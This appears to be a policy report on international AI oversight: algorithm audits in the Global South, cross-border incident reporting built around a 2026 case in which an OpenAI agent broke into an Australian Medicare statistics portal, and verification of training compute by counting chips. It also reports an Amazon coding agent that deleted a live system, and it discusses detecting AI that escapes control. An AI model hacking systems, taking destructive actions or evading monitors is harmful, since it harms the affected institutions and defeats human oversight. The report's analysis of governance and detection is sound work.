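Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the auditing organisation Eticas, raise a more basic objection, that the institutes study the dangers of frontier models while governments in the Global South use other AI systems on their citizens with hardly any scrutiny. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty independent reviews, published in the past decade, of systems in use in all of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the southern half of Asia.

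Their best example is a child-welfare system in a Latin American country that they can't name for legal reasons. It scores 3.9 million children and produces monthly lists for local childhood offices to follow up. Its headline accuracy figure, which measures how well it ranks children by risk across all possible cut-off points, was 0.94 out of 1. But the event it predicts, entry into a programme that separates a child from the family, happens to only about 3 children in 1,000. A model can score well on such a rare event largely by correctly ranking the many children who were never at risk. At the cut-off in use, the system missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published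 it.

No test of a frontier model would have caught these faults, because they lie in one country's records and in how its officials use the scores. The main point of the critique is therefore correct. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the case when they write that none of the institutes has a mandate to examine systems in use. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a multiyear mandate to assess AI systems deployed in African contexts. The joint exercises covered fraud and privacy as well as catastrophic risks, and two of the three used models that were already public. But none examined a welfare score or any other system a government was using to make decisions about people.

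The institutes do not appear to have answered the critique directly. The closest to a reply is a paper from Singapore's institute, which UK AISI summarises, on testing whole AI systems rather than models. The paper recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reaches it. These recommendations would help an auditor, but they do not make anyone responsible for auditing.

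The institutes could also fairly say that they have no authority over another country's welfare ministry. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to decide who receives welfare, but was refused access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that authority is the problem, and they want development banks, aid agencies and foundations to solve it. These organisations fund many of the systems and could require independent evaluation, with publication agreed in advance, as a condition of funding. Eticas sells audits and would benefit from such a rule. The proposal is still sound, because a funder can impose it without waiting for a new law.

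### Proposed remedies

The Panel suggests regional AI safety institutes. These make sense for languages spoken in several countries, such as Kiswahili, and a group of countries is more likely than a single one to get model access from a developer. Some of the work is affordable. South African universities built and tested a collection of social media posts in five languages using their own computers and some paid cloud services, without dedicated funding. But projects that rely on companies' free credits can lose them, and Adan and colleagues found no access programme that offered long-term use with automatic renewal. Without several years of guaranteed compute and model access, a regional institute would end up supplying translations for other people's tests. Adan and colleagues propose that every member of a joint exercise should run models itself, lead the work on at least one subject,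 including its scoring, and keep the right to reuse the materials.

Mutual recognition would let one government accept another's test results without repeating the work, which would save small countries a lot of money. The network's guide to comparable methods is a step towards this, but its members do not seem to have agreed to recognise each other's results. A government relying only on another's results would also miss whatever the original testers missed. For example, a regulator that accepted an English-only test of Llama-3.1-8B would have seen no unsafe responses, although the model responded unsafely to more than one in ten requests in Swahili. Any agreement should therefore state which languages a result covers.

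Shared test suites are the easiest remedy to start with, but translating an English test is not enough. Canada's team found that one prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Publishing a suite also weakens it, because models can memorise the answers in training. Canada's institute advises evaluators to explain their methods openly but withhold material such as hazardous datasets and jailbreak details. Countries outside the network would then get the methods without some of the most important tests, unless members also shared the withheld material with institutes they trusted.

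The Panel also proposes technical secondments for regulators. An official could spend a year at an established institute learning to run evaluations, then bring the skill home. This is probably the quickest of the four remedies, but it achieves little if the official returns to a ministry with no compute and no testing job. Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly offer a place on an embedded team to someone from a government that has no institute. That person would have to keep the company's secrets, but could at least press the team to test the model in a language its other members don't speak.

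## Reporting AI incidents from one country to another

Tests before release can't catch everything, and some failures happen while a developer is still training a model. Other governments then depend on somebody telling them. News of an AI incident, or of a near miss that could have become one, has to get through six steps before it does another country much good:

1. Detection: somebody notices that an AI system has done something harmful. This can be a user or the victim, but often only the developer has the logs that would show it.
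2. Classification: somebody decides what kind of event it was and how serious. Companies mostly do this themselves, using definitions that differ from one law to the next.
3. Notification: whoever knows about the event tells an authority. A few laws require this of developers.
4. Cross-border sharing: that authority tells other governments. The EU has channels for this among its own members, but no law or treaty on AI incidents requires it worldwide.
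5. Response: the developer restricts or shuts down the model, and national cybersecurity agencies repair the damage. Nobody has the job of coordinating them across countries.
6. Learning: investigators work out what went wrong and publish it. So far this has happened case by case, when a company or government chose to allow it.

### What existing systems require

Lawmakers have concentrated on the third step. The table compares the main legal duties with the voluntary schemes and public databases.

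| System | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Are foreign governments told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | News events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have | Nobody; software gathers news stories for a public website | None | Only if they read the website |
| OECD common reporting framework | The same, described under 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory | Whoever adopts the form, to an authority or database of their choice | None | No |
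| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection | Members of the public submit cases to the database; a language model sorts them | None | Only if they read the website |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Not outside the EU |
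| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same harms | Provider, to the authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Not outside the EU |
| California (SB 53) | Certain incidents that cause injury or involve catastrophic risk | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York (RAISE Act), from January 2027 | Similar to California | Large frontier developer, to a state office | 72 hours | No |
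| G7 Hiroshima Process reports | How a company handles incidents in general | Companies that volunteer, to the OECD, which publishes the reports | None for incidents | They can read the general description |

Four of these eight systems impose a legal duty, but none of those four requires anyone to notify a government outside its own jurisdiction. A foreign ministry can learn from the Hiroshima reports that a company has a procedure for incidents, but not that the company has just had an incident.

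The definitions also leave out a lot. The OECD's is the broadest, and includes violations of human rights and harm to communities. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. California's definition is much narrower. A developer there has to report a loss of control over a model, or theft of its trained parameters, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly copied a foreign ministry's files would usually fall outside all of these.

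In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in awarding public benefits, was due to follow in August 2026. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the duty to report incidents involving these systems will have little practical effect. The delay is also a loss for governments outside Europe that buy similar systems, because European reports would probably have become the best official record of how such systems fail.

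### Why databases built from press reports undercount some countries

Most of what is known about AI incidents worldwide comes from journalists. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses data from the OECD monitor to show documented incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and describes the growth as exponential. Some of that increase is surely real, but journalists also wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT came out, and a count of news events can't separate a rise in incidents from a rise in coverage.

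The same weakness distorts comparisons between countries. An incident enters one of these databases only if the victim realises that AI was involved, a journalist hears about it, an outlet publishes the story, and the database's software or volunteers can read the language. If, to use invented numbers, each step succeeded 80% of the time in Britain and 50% of the time in Malawi, the database would hold 41% of British incidents and about 6% of Malawian ones. Malawi would then look more than six times safer even if both countries had the same number of incidents.

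The OECD originally built its monitor on English-language articles, which made the last step especially hard for much of the world. The MIT tracker adds useful detail on types of harm, but it can classify only the cases that people submit. Systems that officials use without the public's knowledge are also likely to be missing. One example is the Latin American child-welfare score that Eticas audited, because the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

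These databases are still useful because they are free and anyone can search them for earlier failures of a system they plan to buy. They are much less suitable for warning of new problems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It rates incident databases as highly feasible to use but of only medium value for detection.

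### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament by the Australian government, to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved both public and non-public data.

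OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

The dates below are in Australian time. The last date and the alert to the signals directorate come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

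| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
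| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator all know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Detecting the breach took most of the time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in in July had led it to re-examine billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing, although its security centre operates around the clock. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The wider review was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 GPUs to search some 50 petabytes of data.

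OpenAI then waited at least 29 days. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but accepted that it should have passed on partial information sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response.

The final delay occurred largely because of how the incident was classified. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where members of the public report flaws in Services Australia's websites. Staff checked that inbox once a day and treated the message as a routine tip-off. It would probably have reached ministers faster if the subject line had mentioned that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government server. But Services Australia shares the blame, because it took 12 days to ask for details even though the email offered a briefing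 and explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He was right to take it seriously, because the government might have learned of a much worse breach through the same inbox, after the same 92 days.

### Applying the existing duties to the breach

None of the duties in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the breach. It probably didn't count as a reportable incident under California's law, because nobody had been injured and no catastrophe was in prospect. If it had counted, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, 15 days after it documented the breach, to report it to an emergency office in Sacramento. New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, its 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, and it wouldn't have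 required OpenAI to inform the Australian government either.

The EU's reporting duty probably didn't apply either, since the model was internal and the harm was in Australia. If it had, a report to Brussels would have been due by 17 August under the voluntary code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Ordinary data-breach laws usually require the organisation that suffered the intrusion to report it, which it can't do until it notices the intrusion. The press-based databases had nothing to record until newspapers covered the story in late September.

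Australia was not alone in this position. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. These duties generally did not require OpenAI to also inform those organisations' governments, and a small hospital or university may not know which ministry to call.

### A 24-hour rule on the health model

The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, offer a model for sharing such news quickly. When a country detects a worrying disease event, its officials ask four questions:

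- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

National authorities have 48 hours to assess urgent reports. If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can share the information with other governments in confidence, and can ask a government to verify a rumour from another source.

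An AI version could ask about harm instead of health impact, and about restrictions on the AI system instead of on travel. The Medicare breach would have met this test. Its impact was probably not serious, but it was unexpected and had already crossed a border. Information Age describes it as the first of its kind in Australia. Those two answers would be enough, regardless of the risk of restrictions.

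Suppose OpenAI had been given 24 hours from 12 August to tell the US government, which then had the 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification. Australia would have heard by about 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email and 34 days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office. That is a large improvement for a rule that requires only a short message.

But copying the health rule word for word would not have achieved this. The Regulations require states to report, and the US government could not have passed on a breach that no law required OpenAI to disclose to it. An AI rule therefore also needs to require companies to report to their governments. It should require the company to alert the affected organisation directly as well, so that a slow or unwilling government can't hold up the warning. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, left the WHO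 in January 2026, so it may not accept a similar obligation for AI.

Another problem is that the reporting deadline runs from when somebody discovers the event, as it does in the California, New York and EU rules, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. It even gives companies a slight reason not to look. Lawmakers could require developers to check the logs of any agent with internet access within a fixed period. Continuous checks would presumably cost less than searching 50 petabytes afterwards, though they would still burden smaller developers.

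The four questions would also make countries report too many incidents. AI agents act across borders all the time, and so far nearly everything they do wrong has been unexpected, so almost any intrusion would get two yeses. A centre that received thousands of notices could easily miss the important one. Requiring three yeses would cut the number, but would make the Medicare breach a borderline case. It seems better to name a few events that always count, such as unauthorised access to a government system or a model copying itself outside its developer's control, and use the questions for everything else. The Regulations similarly list a few diseases, including smallpox, that countries must always report.

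Liability is a harder problem to fix. Companies may delay reporting incidents because they fear lawsuits, much as governments have delayed reporting outbreaks because they feared trade restrictions. A rule could say that the first notice is not an admission of fault and that prosecutors can't use it as evidence, though they could still obtain the underlying logs. The rule should also allow incomplete notices, which would address OpenAI's stated reason for waiting.

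### A nuclear-style convention and a response centre

In April 1986, a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the nature, time and location of the accident. Each state also names a contact point.

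This approach usefully puts the duty to report on the country where the problem began. For AI, that would be the country that hosts the developer, which is best placed to demand the facts. The convention's high threshold makes over-reporting unlikely, but it would also have excluded the Medicare breach, whose direct effects were minor. A similar convention for AI would work for large accidents but miss most of the warnings that come before them.

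AI incidents can be easier to hide than nuclear accidents, which weakens the comparison further. Radiation drifts over borders and any country with a detector can measure it, so concealing an accident is risky. An AI agent can copy files from a foreign server without leaving any sign that the victim recognises. The nuclear convention also lets each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and governments would surely want the same freedom for military AI. The convention doesn't settle who pays for the damage, which probably made it easier to agree. An AI convention could leave compensation to a separate negotiation for the same reason.

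A notice is of limited use to a government that can't act on it. A second 1986 convention covers assistance after a nuclear accident, and under it the IAEA passes on requests for help. An international response centre for AI could do similar work. It would need staff on duty at all hours, a current list of contacts in every country and company, and engineers able to read a developer's logs. In the Medicare case, such a centre could have recognised what OpenAI's email meant and phoned someone senior in Canberra. A country with no cybersecurity agency of its own would benefit more.

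The centre could ask a developer to suspend a model but would depend on the developer to do it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. It would also collect details of unrepaired flaws in government systems around the world, making it an obvious target for spies. It could reduce that risk by recording only that a breach had occurred and putting the victim in touch with the developer to share the details. Victims also want some secrecy. Information Age found that Australian government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Victims and developers would be more willing to use the centre if it promised confidentiality until the victim had repaired its systems, with a limit of a few weeks.

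### Confidential reports of near misses

The aviation industry uses reports of near misses as evidence. Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the industry. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Over-reporting is not much of a problem because the analysts look for patterns and nobody has to respond to each report within hours.

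A system that let engineers report AI incidents in confidence would fill a gap and help the whole industry. Many of the most informative incidents harm no one outside the company, such as when a monitor stops an agent that tries to get around a restriction. Companies have little reason to publish these incidents, even though competitors may be about to repeat them.

But the anonymity that protects pilots is hard to reproduce for AI developers. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report was about. The body that runs the system would have to combine several cases before publishing, and might have to wait months to collect enough. It should also be separate from any regulator, as NASA is separate from the agency that licenses pilots.

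Immunity would be wrong for a case like the Medicare breach, where a victim had a right to know. Governments could keep the two channels apart, with a fast, compulsory one for events that affect outsiders and a confidential one for near misses inside a company. Some companies would try to report events that affected outsiders as near misses. Governments could discourage this by withdrawing immunity for any event that turned out to have an outside victim.

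Aviation rules also require the state where an accident happens to promptly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, so that they can join the investigation. With AI, the developer is often the first to know, so notice usually has to go from the developer's country to the country where the incident happened. Joint investigation is still worth adopting. Australia had the server and OpenAI had the agent's logs, so neither could fully explain the breach alone.

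### Monitoring from outside

All of these designs rely on a company or government to come forward. Bollinger and colleagues propose a monitoring body that would look for signs of trouble in open sources, using methods that investigators have developed for cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. They give the highest priority to three ways of looking:

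- collecting conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly, and searching them for deception or disobedience;
- using internet records to spot a system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself to other servers;
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of AI incidents. A proposed body would be federated across countries and independent of AI developers. It would work with AI safety institutes to get access to non-public information, and could begin with philanthropic funding.

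The main advantage of reporting incidents across borders is that it could warn countries whose governments receive no information from companies. It would also cover systems after deployment, when laboratory tests are no longer much help. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked for a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

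The proposal would probably not have caught the Medicare breach. The agent was running inside OpenAI, so no user could post its conversation. It hacked a server to answer a question about medical spending, which closely matches one of the listed traces, but only OpenAI could see the mismatch between the task and the agent's actions. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting unexpected connections as low in feasibility unless regulators provide access to more data. They published on 23 June, four days after the breach, and noted that they could not validate their methods because nobody had yet confirmed a real loss of control.

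They also say the most reliable point for detection is traffic to the companies that run models for customers. There are few of these companies, and a capable agent has to contact one of them each time it reasons. However, this traffic is visible to cloud providers but mostly not to outside investigators, which seems to conflict with the claim that the body would not need the cooperation of AI companies. Outsiders could observe even less of an agent that runs on its owner's computers.

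Secrecy is thus less of a problem for this design than for the others, but false alarms are more of one. People post invented or misleading conversations, and ordinary automated software can be mistaken for an AI agent because it can work just as fast. The body could be sued if it wrongly accused a company, and publishing its methods would teach others how to avoid them. It would work best as a second source, whose findings could prompt a government to ask a developer a specific question. A reporting rule could strengthen it by requiring the developer to answer, much as the WHO can ask a health ministry about a rumour.

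### What governments have promised

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is the closest thing to an international commitment on incident alerts. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, the French president said participants in the talks had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society groups, and invites further endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments. It no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI,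 which left nine companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes the United States, China, Australia, Google or Meta.

The declaration's details are weaker than its headline promise. The signatories commit to early warning systems and call rapid alerts "essential", but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadline, names no contact points and doesn't define a serious incident. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth. The objection is fair, although the declaration covers the right events. It mentions cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm, so a breach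 like the one in Australia would fit. Governments also commit to secure channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that a company prefers to keep quiet.

Australia has gone further on its own, with plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

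The rule doesn't exist yet. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review in November, but the relevant one is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals have no start date. The government at first released the recommendations without the findings behind them, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. The full report by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, is now public. It has chapters on the incident, reporting obligations and approaches in other countries, so governments that want to copy Australia's conclusions can also study the reasoning.

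The planned offence and the planned reporting duty could also conflict. A company that reports an incident quickly might give prosecutors the evidence they need to charge it, and its lawyers will recognise that risk. Parliament could reduce the conflict by treating a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

A national law of this kind would protect Australians reasonably well, because OpenAI and its competitors want to do business there. Sierra Leone could pass the same law but would have much less influence over these companies. Smaller countries would gain more from a rule that several large markets enforced together, requiring companies to notify every affected country on the same form and by the same deadline. The OECD's reporting framework could supply the form, and the Paris signatories could start by exchanging the names of officials who can be reached at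 night.

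## International inspection and the verification of computing power

A duty to report incidents works only if companies are honest about them. International inspection relies less on honesty, because an outside body checks whether states and companies are keeping their promises. Arms control experts call this verification. It is the strongest form of monitoring, but no international body has the authority to do it for AI. Researchers have worked out how it might operate, mostly by borrowing from nuclear power, aviation and banking.

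### Why inspectors would count chips

Inspectors can find and count large data centres more easily than algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy. A large data centre takes up land and uses enough electricity for thousands of homes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that the number of operations a chip performs can be measured and roughly indicates what a model can do.

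Very few firms make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count nearly every new chip.

The number of chips limits how much training anyone can do. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is:

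operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so in practice they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The run would cross the threshold after 29 days.

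An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates of a training run could set an upper limit on the computation used. 10,000 H100s need almost 12 days to reach 10²⁵ operations even at full speed, so a shorter run on them can't have crossed that threshold. The inspector needs the developer's logs for a more precise figure. Ansari notes that the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves and has no independent technical way to check them.

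### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips are. An agency that combined their main features would work roughly like this:

1. States declare their data centres and AI chips when they join. The agency tracks each new chip from the factory to a registered site.
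2. Developers declare their large training runs. Inspectors visit the sites, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They may also rerun part of a declared run to see whether they get the same result.
3. The agency searches for undeclared sites with satellite images, electricity records and tips from whistleblowers. If something looks wrong, it sends inspectors at short notice, which is known as a challenge inspection.
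4. If the inspectors confirm a breach, the agency reports it to governments. The IAEA can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Some AI proposals would also let the agency shut down the chips.

The final step is politically weak because the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, can both veto Security Council resolutions. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after an agency detects a violation.

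Searching for hidden sites is the hardest step technically. The table combines their estimates of what satellites can find with the formula above, again assuming H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Power | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No, it fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
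| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely, its cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and hiding it is difficult | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on training. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The lowest limit is the hardest to enforce, because a single container of chips could break it in under ten months, whereas breaking the highest within a year takes a site that is very hard to hide. The estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from one open study. Its software found every data centre of that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

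Chips that already exist are another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but have located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but around a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

An agency would also need time to acquire its powers. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos) reviews critics who point out that the IAEA opened in 1957 but gained its strongest inspection powers, under the Additional Protocol, only in 1997. Some states still do not accept these powers. A planned US-Saudi nuclear deal omits the protocol, although the IAEA's chief called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). An AI agency's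 inspection rights would probably also vary by country.

### Certifying whole countries, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results. It can't impose penalties, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. Governments therefore have a strong commercial reason to pass the audits.

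*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system. National regulators would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a developer would tell its regulator about the planned methods, data and hardware. An International AI Organization would audit the regulators and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met international standards.

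These audits would be the main way to find problems. A country that failed would lose its certificate, and certified countries would stop importing products that contain its AI and could also stop selling it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that punishment happens by default and governments have to act together to prevent it.

This design protects trade secrets well because only a company's own government needs to inspect it. But other governments would have to trust American regulators about American companies. The import ban is also much harder to apply than a flight ban, because airport staff can see where a plane comes from, while customs officers can't tell which model helped to write a piece of software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that the system could break down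 if a few large markets left.

Few countries could pass a demanding audit today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides the rules for general-purpose AI into four areas and finds that only the EU has binding, economy-wide rules in all four. Kenya and Japan have economy-wide policies in every area, but none are binding.

### Peer review, as for money laundering

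The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Experts from different governments review each country's laws and test whether those laws achieve 11 expected outcomes in practice. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier, which can cost the listed countries a lot of money.

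Ansari traces the idea of applying this to AI to Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which compares cloud companies with banks. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would verify their customers' identities, record how many chip-hours they use and report large training runs to a national supervisor. Reviewers from other countries would check whether the supervisor acts on these reports. If the supervisor didn't, its country would go on a list, and foreign chip sellers and cloud companies would demand more information from customers in that country or turn them away.

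Governments could start this fairly soon, because it needs no treaty and cloud companies already keep most of the records for billing. But customers can split up their training runs, much as money launderers split up payments. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² each. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this. Developers with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, leave a bigger gap, because no outside company keeps records of what they do.

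### Which tools exist in 2026

Ansari examined 20 technical and administrative mechanisms for governing AI hardware and sorted them into tiers by how ready they are. Some mechanisms appear in more than one tier because they have simple versions but no secure ones.

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls, software that recognises AI training |
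| Needs engineering but no new science | Customer identity checks, a chip registry, locating chips by signal delay |
| Needs research, with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it, built-in limits on linking chips together |

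The tools that work now are useful but imprecise. Power monitoring can show that a site is busy but can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software can recognise training with about 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to fool it.

Verifying the location of chips is the most promising near-term tool. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A worldwide network would need a few dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

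Parts of the more advanced tools already exist. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. The chip can also prove what software it is running, but as of Ansari's April 2026 paper this did not work across several chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. To get around this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an outside device record a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work matches the record.

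No chip will withstand a determined intelligence service, but Ansari argues that it's enough if tampering costs companies more than compliance does and leaves traces when states do it. A state could secretly alter a few chips in a laboratory, but hardly thousands. A backdoor inserted at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

The bigger difficulty is that secure mechanisms on chips may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough data centres use them. Counting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking that makes such controls possible to erode between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay. On-site inspection is the main exception, because it already works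 and suits a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as established but invasive, and suggests using export controls to test verification methods before a treaty depends on them.

### Calls for a slowdown that others can verify

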